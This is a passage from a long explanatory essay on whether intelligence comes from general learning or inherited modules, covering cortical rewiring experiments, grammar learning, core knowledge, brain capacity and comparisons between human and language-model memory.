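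Goldfeder and colleagues object that universal intelligence is not a feasible goal because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. They are right that no finite system can be fully general, but one can still be more general than another, just as temperatures can be compared even though nothing reaches absolute zero.

### Google DeepMind's version of the scale

Google DeepMind has since used the measure to describe what might follow human-level AI. *What comes after AGI?*, a November essay (Genewein, 2026), presents general intelligence as a continuum. The longer paper it is based on, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, marks three points on that continuum. The first is AGI, a system about as capable as the median person at most mental tasks. The second, far above it, is artificial superintelligence, which outperforms very large groups of experts, and the end point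 is AIXI.

Genewein and colleagues use the score to justify talking about more and less intelligence without drawing exact boundaries, and say they don't use it literally. They put a system that matched human experts in every field somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. They also expect real progress to be uneven. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because today's models already are, and to reach the human median last on the tasks that are hardest for machines.

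They suggest that readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad could count only tasks of present or future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. This would answer much of LeCun's complaint about the vast number of useless functions, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is the best possible agent.

Even without such a limit, AIXI may lose to a specialised program on a particular set of tests, as Genewein and colleagues note. AIXI is certain to outperform the specialised program only as the set gets broader, and only if it has learned from the same data. The theory therefore supports both LeCun's view that specialists can do better at their own tasks and Hassabis's view that breadth is a real property that systems have to different degrees.

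Human performance is an awkward reference point because it improves with tools such as textbooks and computers. In principle, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit the experts in their definition to the technology of 2010. They also considered calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the results. They decided against this definition partly because it might suggest that people had become obsolete, when people would still be needed to decide which results were worth having.

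However far AI surpasses people, it will remain well short of AIXI, because signals can't travel faster than light, building things takes time and energy, and some problems need more computation than any machine could perform. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that these limits would stop AI near the human level, at least when many systems work together. But they add that the limits don't help much in predicting whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

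## How much of the mind is built in before learning starts

The one-procedure view of the cortex and massive modularity both allow inherited assumptions about the world, but they disagree about how detailed those assumptions are. Researchers can test this by giving a patch of developing cortex input it wouldn't normally receive and looking at what it becomes.

### Ferrets that saw with auditory cortex

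The neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and colleagues experimented on newborn ferrets, whose brains are still at a very early stage of development. They cut off the sound signals to the auditory thalamus, which normally relays them to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the animals' auditory cortex developed with visual signals.

In normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges tilted at a particular angle. Neighbouring neurons mostly respond best to similar angles, and around some points the angles are arranged like a pinwheel. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, showed stripes to four rewired ferrets and found a similar map in their auditory cortex. Individual neurons there were as selective about angle as neurons in normal visual cortex. But the map was less orderly, with about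 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre instead of 4.5, and its long-range connections were partway between those of normal visual and normal auditory cortex. The auditory cortex of two ordinary ferrets did not respond to the stripes.

The animals could also use these signals. In a follow-up experiment, rewired ferrets learned to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds. They treated lights as lights even when relying mainly on the rerouted pathway, and their performance collapsed after researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) dispute most claims that cortex can change its function, but they call this a powerful demonstration.

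### Grammar in the visual cortex

Researchers can't reroute a baby's nerves, but blindness from birth also deprives the visual cortex of its usual input. Earlier studies found that this cortex becomes active when blind people read Braille or think of verbs. *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults* (Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 2011) tested whether it was processing language or only responding to sound and mental effort. Blind and sighted adults were scanned during a memory task with five kinds of recording. One kind, "jabberwocky" sentences, had normal grammar but used nonsense words such as "florp" in place of nouns, verbs and adjectives.

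| Recording | Sentence structure | Real words | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | yes | yes | 82% |
| Jabberwocky sentences | yes | few | 80% |
| Lists of words | no | yes | 80% |
| Lists of nonsense words | no | no | 72% |
| Speech played backwards | no | no | 76% |

In the blind participants, three regions on the left side of the visual cortex responded more to recordings with sentence structure than to lists, and more to real words than to nonsense, as the classic language areas of sighted people do. If effort explained the activity, the sentences should have produced the least, because they were the easiest to remember. The groups were small, with seven or eight blind people for each region.

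The age at which someone loses their sight also matters. *A Sensitive Period for Language in the Visual Cortex* (Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 2011) found that visual cortex responded more to sentences than to backwards speech in people blind from birth, but not in people who went blind later.

Visual cortex is very unlikely to have evolved to process grammar. If it does help blind people process sentences, a brain region can take part in language without an inherited design for it. But blind people also have the usual language areas, so these scans don't show that visual cortex could learn a language by itself.

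### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Face recognition is a favourite example of an inherited module. People and monkeys have face patches, small areas of the visual system that respond more to faces than to other objects. These patches are in nearly the same places in every individual.

*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) describes three macaques raised without ever seeing a face. Carers in welders' masks played with them several times a day. The monkeys had toys and furry surrogates, and could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain.

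Ordinary macaques develop face patches gradually over their first five or six months. At comparable ages and later, the face-deprived monkeys had only weak and inconsistent responses to faces, or no face patches at all. But they had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, and a normal map of the visual field. Their hand-selective areas averaged 311 cubic millimetres, compared with 202 in ordinary monkeys. The deprivation had therefore prevented normal face patches from forming without damaging the visual system as a whole.

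This does not explain why face patches normally form in the same places. Newborn macaques already have a map of the visual field throughout their visual system, including a strip that represents the centre of gaze. Arcaro and colleagues propose that monkeys look straight at faces, so signals from faces keep arriving at that strip, and ordinary learning builds a face patch there. If they are right, an inherited map and a habit of looking at faces are enough to make a learned face patch look like an inherited module.

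The habit of looking at faces might be inherited. Ordinary monkeys looked preferentially at faces before they had face patches, but the three face-deprived monkeys didn't, so Arcaro and colleagues conclude that monkeys have to learn the preference. However, Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, cites an earlier study in which monkeys raised without seeing faces did prefer them on first exposure. Three animals are too few to settle the question. Even if the tendency to look at faces is inherited, it would need far less built-in detail than an inherited ability to recognise them.

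Newborn monkeys don't have face patches, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the patches are inherited but waste away without use. An inherited growth programme could still build them if it needs exposure to faces to finish.

### New functions or old ones unmasked

Makin and Krakauer accept that brains change after blindness, deafness or injury, but they deny that cortex takes on new functions. They would call a change reorganisation only if an area received a new kind of input, performed a computation it could not perform before, and affected behaviour by doing so. They argue that no natural case meets all three conditions. They think that when an area loses its main input, existing connections that were too weak to notice become stronger and reveal abilities the area already had.

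Researchers used cooling to temporarily switch off a brain area that normally helps cats locate sounds. Three cats deafened soon after birth became much worse at locating things by sight, while hearing cats did not. In the deaf cats, the area still helped with location but now used information from the eyes. Some of its neurons respond to sight even in hearing cats, so the connections were already there.

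Similarly, an area that responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people when they feel a model of a hand. Children born with dense cataracts can see something as soon as surgeons remove the cataracts, even at age 12, and they are susceptible to some of the usual visual illusions. This would be surprising if other abilities had fully taken over their visual cortex.

The ferret results are harder to explain this way, because the ferrets' auditory cortex received a new input and developed a new map. Makin and Krakauer answer that an animal doesn't need a map of angles to detect a light. Rewired ferrets could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision. This task requires more than detecting light, but it doesn't test whether the ferrets used the map.

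Language in blind people's visual cortex is the most disputed case. Makin and Krakauer argue that activity in a brain area doesn't prove the area contributes anything. Magnetic pulses to the back of the head do disrupt blind people's Braille reading and use of words, but the pulses can also affect other brain areas. According to *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, fine differences in word meaning are hard to detect in early visual cortex in both blind and sighted people, though this cortex might contribute to understanding sentences instead.

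In *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider the three conditions reasonable, but reply that stronger existing connections don't seem enough to explain why activity in blind people's visual cortex depends on the task and its difficulty, as it does with grammar and arithmetic. Their review finds that this cortex keeps much of its normal internal layout while becoming more closely linked with networks for language and mental control. The preserved layout fits an inherited plan, and the closer links fit the idea that an area's role depends on the signals it receives.

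Even if Makin and Krakauer are right, their account supports the modular view less than it might seem to. They explain the ferret results by suggesting that auditory and visual cortex already perform similar operations on whatever signals arrive. That is close to the idea that all cortex runs one procedure, although they limit it to areas with similar structure and doubt that it would extend to the frontal lobes. Together, the experiments fit better with a cortex that inherits a rough layout and learns much of the rest than with one that starts out uniform and blank or one made of many specialized modules that are finished at birth.

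### Too few bits for a blueprint

Zador argues that animals must inherit a great deal, because they can do so much so soon after birth. A colt can walk within hours. Different species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. The instructions for such behaviour must be in the genome, which raises the problem of how they fit there.

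Cannell's figures already showed that the genome can't record the strength of every connection in the brain. It also can't list which neurons connect to which. Zador's *Critique of Pure Learning* uses round figures of 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. A list that goes through the neurons in order only has to name the target of each connection, which takes about 37 bits because 2³⁷ is about 1.4 × 10¹¹. The full list would therefore take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, while the human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits.

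list of connections: 10¹⁴ × 37 bits ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ bits

genome: 3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits

The list would therefore need roughly 600,000 times as much space as the whole genome provides. The genome of the small worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has room for such a list. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table with a yes or no for every possible connection takes 302 × 302 = 91,204 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million bits.

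This rules out a blueprint that lists every connection in a human brain, but not compact rules for wiring one. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size. It is harder to say whether short rules can produce a network that already has a useful skill.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this with a network of about 600,000 connections that reads handwritten digits. A second network, with only about 2,000 adjustable numbers, represented the genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, it calculated how strongly to connect them. The researchers trained the large network for a while, adjusted the small one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the process.

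The small network could build a large one that read 94 percent of new digits correctly before any training. A network with random connections gets 10 percent, and a fully trained one gets about 98 percent. Even when the small network, the "genome", was more than a thousand times smaller than the network it built, the large network read 79 percent correctly.

At 32 bits each, 2,000 numbers take up 64,000 bits. One percent of the human genome could hold more than 900 sets of rules that size. Reading digits is much simpler than judging a mate or understanding a sentence, so we can't infer much from this about how many specialists people actually inherit. But the genome's limited size doesn't rule out hundreds of them.

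The rules in the experiment varied in how broadly they applied. Rules learned from digits slightly slowed a network's learning when it was then trained on pictures of clothing. When the researchers used colour photographs and a deeper network, rules for the first two layers helped the network learn to read house numbers. A genome could therefore supply a finished skill, general preparation for seeing, or both.

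Zador's examples are also stronger evidence about other animals than about people. Human babies are far more helpless than colts, and he calls humans an outlier because they spend so long learning. Like Henrich, he credits human success mainly to culture.

### Children and patterns nobody had taught them

Behavioural experiments test more directly whether people use the same kind of learning on unrelated material. In *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*, Pitt, Leib and colleagues (2026) tested 141 children aged 3 to 13. Some went to preschools in California, but most were Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon who live mainly by hunting, gathering, fishing and farming. The patterns in the test were arbitrary, so evolution and culture are unlikely to have prepared the children for them in particular.

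In the first experiment, 97 children watched an adult place coloured balls in bins, for instance one red ball, two blue ones, one red and two blue. The children then had about 50 seconds to continue without feedback. In the second, Tsimane' children saw rows of shapes and made a "sibling" of each row out of different shapes, sometimes with more kinds of shape or more spaces to fill. Forty-five percent of these new rows exactly matched one of the researchers' target answers.

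To find out how the children did it, the researchers used a model of program induction, which means working out a program that could have produced the data. The model hid one item in a child's response, searched for programs that fitted the rest, and used those programs to predict the hidden item. It built the programs from about twenty general operations, such as repeating, reversing and counting, and favoured shorter ones.

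Suppose a child lays out the shapes ABCCBA and the last one is hidden, leaving ABCCB. A program that writes ABC and then reverses it predicts A, which is correct. A simpler model tracks only which shape follows which, so it predicts C, because C came after B earlier in the sequence.

In the first experiment, the program model predicted the hidden item 90 percent of the time for children who hadn't yet fully learned to count. Across the groups, it beat the next best model by an average of 35 percent, and it was the best predictor for 95 of the 97 children. It also did best for the 21 who had never been to school. In the second experiment, it was 60 to 80 percent accurate for children who couldn't fully count.

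The simpler models were weak competitors. They used only how common each item was, or the one or two items before the gap, and Pitt and colleagues acknowledge that one short response gives such models little to learn from. A harder test would compare the program model with a neural network already trained on many other sequences. The researchers scored correctness separately from predictability, and it averaged 82 percent in the first experiment. The separate score matters because a child who put every ball in the same bin would be perfectly predictable but not correct.

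These results are good evidence that young children look for rules in unfamiliar material, but they don't rule out specialised learning mechanisms, as Pitt and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, the children might have used machinery that evolved for language. Pitt and colleagues answer that machinery that also works on balls and meaningless shapes is better described as a mechanism for learning patterns in general. An evolutionary psychologist could reply that modules often respond to things they didn't evolve for. But a module that works on almost anything is hard to distinguish from a general learning mechanism.

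### Grammar from too little evidence

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children don't hear enough to work out their language's grammar by general learning alone, so they must inherit some knowledge of how grammars work. Philosophers and linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

Chomsky's best-known example is how children learn to form questions. To turn "The man is happy" into a question, a child could move the first "is" to the front, or move the "is" that belongs to the main clause. Both rules give "Is the man happy?" But with "The man who is tall is happy," moving the first "is" gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", which no English speaker would say, while moving the main clause's "is" gives "Is the man who is tall happy?" He thought that children rarely hear questions complicated enough to show which rule is right, yet they settle on the correct one.

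In 1987 the linguists Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got 30 children aged three to five to ask such questions. The children made mistakes, but none that came from moving the first "is". This is good evidence that children are biased towards rules based on phrases rather than word order. It doesn't show that the bias is specific to language, since people also organise plans and tunes into parts within parts.

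Researchers can now use neural networks to test what a learner without inherited grammar would do. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained standard networks on transcripts of speech to young children. The networks learned the common word patterns well, but they formed questions in a way that was closer to the wrong rule. This supports Chomsky, at least for learning from text alone. In the same year, Shikhar Murty and colleagues found that transformers could switch to the phrase-based rule if training continued long after they seemed to have finished learning. The training examples were artificial, so it is unclear whether ordinary speech to children would have the same effect.

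The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much language a model can learn from at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by the age of ten or twelve. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. On a large set of sentence pairs, it assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence about 86 percent of the time, close to an individual person's score of about 89 percent. When trained on only 10 million words, it scored about 81 percent. A general network can therefore learn much of English grammar from a childhood's worth of words, though a model with a high average can still fail on the rare sentences that interested Chomsky.

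BabyLM models have some advantages over children. They receive text already divided into words, and some early winners went through it hundreds of times, though the organisers limited this to ten passes in 2025. But children can see what people are talking about and ask questions. Adding pictures hasn't yet helped the models much. In 2024 no entry in the track for text and images beat the organisers' baseline models.

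Large language models use vastly more data. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the BabyLM limit. A child who heard 10 million words a year would need 2.7 million years to hear as much. (At that rate a person would hear only 800 million words in 80 years, so Cannell's estimate of 10 billion in a lifetime looks high.)

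The comparison exaggerates how much worse the machines are at learning grammar, because Qwen3's text covers more than a hundred languages and includes law, chemistry and computer code, which no child knows. Even so, the difference is so large that people probably have better biases, a better learning procedure or much more informative experience, and perhaps all three.

### Objects, numbers and a camera on a child's head

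The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke extends the case for inherited knowledge beyond language, arguing that babies start with a few systems of core knowledge, including ones for objects, numbers, places and other people. The system for objects leads babies to expect that solid things will keep existing when out of sight and won't pass through each other. In a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-olds looked longer when a rotating screen seemed to pass through a box hidden behind it than when it stopped at the box.

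Babies can learn a lot in five months, so newborns provide stronger evidence of what is built in. In 2009 Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues played newborns repeated groups of 4 or 12 sounds. The babies, about two days old on average, looked longer at pictures with the matching number of objects. They are unlikely to have learned to match sounds with objects by number in two days. But an inherited rough sense of number is very far from arithmetic, which children have to learn.

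Experiments with machines can show whether later abilities need such a start. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between 6 and 25 months of age, and on transcripts of 37,500 things people said to the child. The network learned to associate words with images that occurred at the same time. Given a word and four images from the child's own surroundings, it picked the right image 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. With new pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, it was right only about 35 percent of the time.

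The network had no built-in rules for learning words, so its success showed that a child could begin to learn everyday nouns by association. The result is more impressive because the training data covered only about 1 percent of one child's waking life. But the network worked from written transcripts, whereas a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound.

Work on vision alone has also had mixed results. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on 200 hours of video from one child, and reported in 2024 that the best did about 70 percent as well on visual tasks as a strong network trained on a standard collection of photographs. In the same year, Bria Long and colleagues described BabyView, a larger collection of video from cameras worn by young children. Networks trained on it improved with more data but still fell well short of those trained on selected photographs. Networks can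 learn a lot about objects from what a child sees, but current ones learn less from it than children do.

The most direct challenge to Spelke came in 2025, when Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues tested a network that had learned by predicting hidden parts of videos. Its prediction errors rose when an object vanished or did something else impossible, much as babies look longer at such events. Versions trained on about a week's worth of video still did better than chance. The videos weren't filmed from a baby's point of view, so the experiment doesn't reproduce an infant's experience, but it shows that a learner can acquire some expectations about objects without inheriting them. Babies may still inherit theirs, since evolution could have built in expectations that can also be learned.

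### Findings that would tell the two views apart

If learning can build specialised areas, finding them in adults doesn't show that they are inborn. A more informative test is whether they appear without the experience needed to learn them. If monkeys raised without seeing faces consistently recognised individuals in the first photographs of faces they saw, that would be strong evidence for an inherited module. If they merely preferred looking at faces, an inherited preference combined with a general learner would explain it just as well.

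Brain damage around birth provides another test. A general learner should often be able to rebuild an ability in other tissue, while an inherited module might be impossible to replace. Some children who lose the language areas on the left side before or soon after birth develop normal language using the matching areas on the right. Makin and Krakauer point out that the right side normally helps with language, so it isn't starting from scratch. In 2000 Martha Farah and colleagues described a 16-year-old called Adam, whose visual cortex was damaged on both sides when he was one day old. He had never learned to recognise faces properly, though he was much better at recognising objects. That favours some inherited specialisation for faces, but it is one case, and he also had some trouble with objects. Finding children who lost the language areas on both sides at birth and still learned to speak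 normally would be much stronger evidence for a general learner.

Models could help if researchers tested the same learner in several domains. If one network, given about as much experience as a child gets, learned grammar, objects and other people's intentions at about the rate children do, and made the same mistakes, there would be little reason to propose a separate inherited mechanism for each. If it kept failing at grammar however researchers changed its general design, and a small addition useful only for grammar fixed the problem, the case for a language module would be much stronger. Researchers could run a version of this test on children, based on Pitt and colleagues' method, by checking whether the operations that explain a child's ball-sorting also predict that child's errors in counting and in forming questions, or whether each task needs a different set.

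## Whether more memory and speed bring new kinds of thought

Even if people use much the same learning machinery for nearly everything, that doesn't explain why no chimpanzee has learned algebra, since chimpanzees also form categories, learn by association and use tools. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), the psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi attribute the difference mainly to information capacity, the amount a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They think genetic changes raised this capacity across the whole human brain, enough to make language, mathematics and other distinctively human abilities possible.

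If humans differ from other animals mainly in mental capacity, other animals should partly succeed at tasks thought to need a uniquely human ability. People should also do better than other animals at very simple tests of learning and memory, which theories based on language or social skill don't predict. A small rise in capacity should sometimes produce an ability that looks entirely new.

### Wooden blocks and thousands of pictures

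Apes have had partial success with language. One project taught a child and a bonobo, from the age of three months, to communicate with symbols on a keyboard. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 to 3.2 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood far more than he produced. He could tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water. But he had trouble when asked to hand over two foods instead of one, which suggests that memory limited him more than grammar did.

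The simplest comparison uses three wooden objects, two of them alike. The learner has to tip over the odd one to find a reward.

| Learner | Trials needed for 90% correct |
|---|---|
| Children aged 6 | 96 |
| Children aged 3 to 5 | 203 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Cats and raccoons | still guessing after 4,800 |

The younger children needed about an eleventh as many trials as the chimpanzees. (Cantlon and Piantadosi write "one fifth", which doesn't match their own figures.) Humans didn't evolve to sort wooden blocks, so a special skill for grammar or for reading other minds doesn't obviously explain the gap. But the figures for children and animals come from separate experiments, and most four-year-olds already know the words "same" and "different". Knowing those words could explain a large part of the advantage. Chimpanzees that have learned symbols for "same" and "different"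 also do better at comparing relations.

People also outperform pigeons and baboons in tests of picture memory. People can remember more than 2,500 new pictures after about five hours of viewing. Pigeons needed 700 sessions to learn 1,000, and baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that people have 50 times a baboon's memory capacity. That ratio is unreliable because the baboons had not reached their limit when the experiment ended. They also had to learn which of two responses went with each picture, whereas the people only had to recognise what they had seen.

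On some tests, chimpanzees do nearly as well as people. After a year of practice, chimpanzees that saw five numerals flash on a screen could touch the numerals' positions in order about as well as people could. With six numerals, the chimpanzees got 65 percent right, compared with 80 percent for people.

People may remember the order of events with a kind of memory that other animals lack. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* reports that five people learned to tell short sequences apart after about 22 trials each, while bonobos never remembered the sequences with any precision. The study tested the idea that other animals store a sequence as a loose collection of traces, without a faithful record of its order. If that is true, giving a bonobo more of its own kind of memory wouldn't close the gap.

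### What a fourth item makes possible

Cantlon and Piantadosi explain how a little more memory could produce a new ability. Suppose a learner can keep only three items in mind. It sees ABA, which contains no repeated pair. With room for a fourth item, it sees ABAB and can replace the four-item list with a shorter rule, "AB twice". It can also use the rule to continue the sequence, which it couldn't do with a memorised list.

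Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this with a program-finding model like the one Pitt and colleagues used on children's patterns. Very short sequences generally had no program shorter than themselves, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them. Once the model could use more than four or five items, it began to find rules.

ABBA is a better example than ABAB because it is harder to complete without learning the pattern. A learner could complete ABAB with two associations, that B follows A and A follows B. Someone who has seen ABBA, CDDC and EFFE can complete GHH with another G, even though G and H are new. To do this, they must match the last item to the first, so they must still remember the first.

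The number of possible patterns of "same" and "different" grows quickly with the number of items. Three items can form only five patterns: AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB and ABC. Four can form 15, five can form 52 and six can form 203. Four is also the smallest number of items that allows a comparison between two separate pairs. Such a comparison is a relation between relations, which is what an analogy requires (dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar).

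Cantlon and Piantadosi also use proofs from computer science. A machine can check that As and Bs alternate with very little memory, since it only has to store the last letter. Checking that a row of As is followed by the same number of Bs requires a count, and longer rows need bigger counts, so no machine with a fixed memory can do it for rows of every length. These proofs are sound, but they don't establish a difference in kind between apes and people, because both have a fixed amount of memory, and a larger fixed memory only makes it possible to count further.

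Children may go through a similar change. Between three and five, most begin to understand that another person can hold a false belief. In one study, the ability to combine several relations accounted for 80 percent of the age-related differences on tests of this understanding. However, Cantlon and Piantadosi say children can relate four items by age five, while a scheme they cite puts this at 11. Vocabulary and many other things also improve in those years. Capacity alone was not enough for the deaf adults in Nicaragua, whose brains were already fully grown when their grasp of false beliefs improved as they learned more signs.

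### An enlarged primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by turning brain tissue into a liquid suspension and counting the cell nuclei. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) gives an average of 86 billion neurons for people, and estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* quotes her as putting the number in the cortex alone at 16 billion for people, 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion for chimpanzees.

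The human brain's 86 billion neurons are roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size. A tenfold increase in neurons from one species to another goes with a brain about 35 times as large among rodents, but only 10 or 11 times as large among primates. A rodent brain as heavy as a human one would hold only about 12 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel therefore calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain, remarkable mainly for its number of neurons.

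Neurons use a lot of energy. Each billion needs about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain, with 86 billion neurons, needs about 516. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, great apes already spend up to eight hours a day finding food. Herculano-Houzel thinks human ancestors could support more neurons only because they learned to cook, which makes food quicker to eat and easier to digest.

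All this fits the capacity theory well, but neuron counts can't be the whole explanation. Gorillas have more neurons than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees use more kinds of tools. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a young child's cortex to stop severe epilepsy. That leaves about 8 billion working cortical neurons, fewer than a gorilla has, and many of these children still learn to talk. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that capacity also depends on how well the parts of a brain share information. This reply is reasonable, but it makes capacity harder to measure, which they acknowledge is a problem.

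Herculano-Houzel estimates that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, an earlier human species, had 76 to 90 billion neurons, which is within the modern range. Neither species left any mathematics, and modern humans left none for most of their history. Brain capacity may have made mathematics possible, but accumulated culture, which Henrich stresses, has to explain why it came so late.

### The case for special adaptations

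Many researchers think natural selection gave people something more specific than extra memory and speed. Some suggest recursion, the ability to put one thought inside another, as in "Mary thinks that it is raining". Others suggest a motive to cooperate and share attention.

The clearest evidence for special adaptations comes from animals with small brains. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that humans are the only primates that imitate sounds, though seals do it too. In 2002, Brian Hare and colleagues showed that dogs are better than chimpanzees at following a person's pointing finger to hidden food, although a dog's cortex has only around half a billion neurons. A general rise in capacity explains neither result, and it doesn't easily explain why toddlers in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment did much better than chimpanzees on social tasks but hardly any better on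 physical ones.

Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that people are born with social biases, but think these mainly affect what a child pays attention to. Children have to learn the rest, and apes that spend a lot of time with humans still don't learn what children learn. They add that watching a demonstration is harder than practising alone, because the learner can't set the pace. In one experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied the first two stages of a puzzle box, but children were the only ones to copy all three.

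They also object that each special adaptation explains ability only in its own field. A gift for grammar, for example, wouldn't make anyone better at remembering pictures. This is a good reason to think that general capacity rose, as the evidence from speech and pointing is to think that other things changed too. Apes struggle with long sentences even when they use keyboards, so their inability to imitate speech can't be all that keeps them from language.

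### How much a person can hold and pass on

Human memory has tight limits. People can keep about four unrelated items in mind, and Cantlon and Piantadosi mention that conversations tend to break up when more than four people take part. They also cite an estimate that long-term memory holds a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, of which language takes up about 12.5 million bits. Over 70 years, a billion bits is less than one bit per waking second.

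Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate how much information passes through a person during a task. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so ten bits pick out one possibility from about 1,000. A good typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters. Record-holders at memory and puzzle contests do little better than 10 bits a second.

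| Activity | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 bits | 1 second | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfold | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

The light-sensitive cells in one eye can pass on more than a billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister don't know why the brain needs billions of neurons to reduce that to a tiny fraction.

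Their measure counts only what changes the outcome of the task, so pressing the right key slightly harder adds nothing (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026). The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, quoted by Case Western Reserve University, considers the estimate airtight for conscious tasks but thinks that unconscious ones such as walking could have much higher rates. The figure is also a poor measure of how much someone is thinking. A chess player who spends 20 minutes choosing one of 32 legal moves transmits five bits, or about 0.004 bits a second, but may be thinking harder than a typist.

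### Comparing people with language models

A language model's long-term memory is held in its parameters, the adjustable strengths of its connections. The makers of the strongest models rarely publish how many parameters they use, but Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion. From experiments with much smaller models, John Morris and colleagues estimated that year that a language model can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, Kimi K2 could hold about 3.6 trillion bits.

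A language model's nearest equivalent to working memory is its context, the text it can consult while producing the next token. By 2025, several models could take in about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. If a token of English carries about four bits of information, a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 400 bits a second.

| | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term store, judged by what it retains | about 1 billion bits | about 3,600 billion bits |
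| Long-term store, judged by physical room | about 500,000 billion bits | 8,000 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter |
| Available at once | about 4 items | about 1 million tokens |
| Output | about 10 bits per second | about 400 bits per second |

The model's memory is 3,600 times the human estimate in the first row, but only about one-sixtieth of the estimate in the second. The billion-bit estimate covers what people can show they remember. The larger one comes from Zheng and Meister, who count synapses as Cannell did but assume half as many. They call the result a vast overestimate, and calculate that someone who took in 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, or about 32 billion bits. Counting synapses may also be the wrong method. Like Gallistel and King, Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, doubts that synapses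 hold lasting memories, partly because most of the tiny spines that carry synapses in one memory region last only about two weeks.

Items in human working memory also differ from tokens. To a chess master, a familiar opening is one item that stands for the positions of many pieces and years of experience with them, while a token is often only part of a word. And a model doesn't use everything in its context equally well, so a long context is more like an open book it can search quickly than like the contents of working memory. The table suggests that machines can already use far more raw text at once than people can, but these differences mean it can't show that a model has 250,000 times a person's working memory.

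### From apes to people to machines

People have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and people can do algebra while chimpanzees can't. Engineers can give a machine a thousand times as much memory as its predecessor. If greater capacity explains the difference between apes and people, it might also produce a similar difference between people and machines. Such a machine would notice patterns that people can't, just as a learner with room for only three items can't notice the pattern ABBA. Cantlon and Piantadosi don't forecast superintelligence, but they say some rules are too long or complex for people to comprehend. Cantlon told Carnegie Mellon University that Darwin was right to see only differences of degree between people and other primates, and that these lead to differences in kind in their thinking. Deutsch would reject the extrapolation to superintelligence because he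 holds that more memory and speed never amount to a difference in kind.

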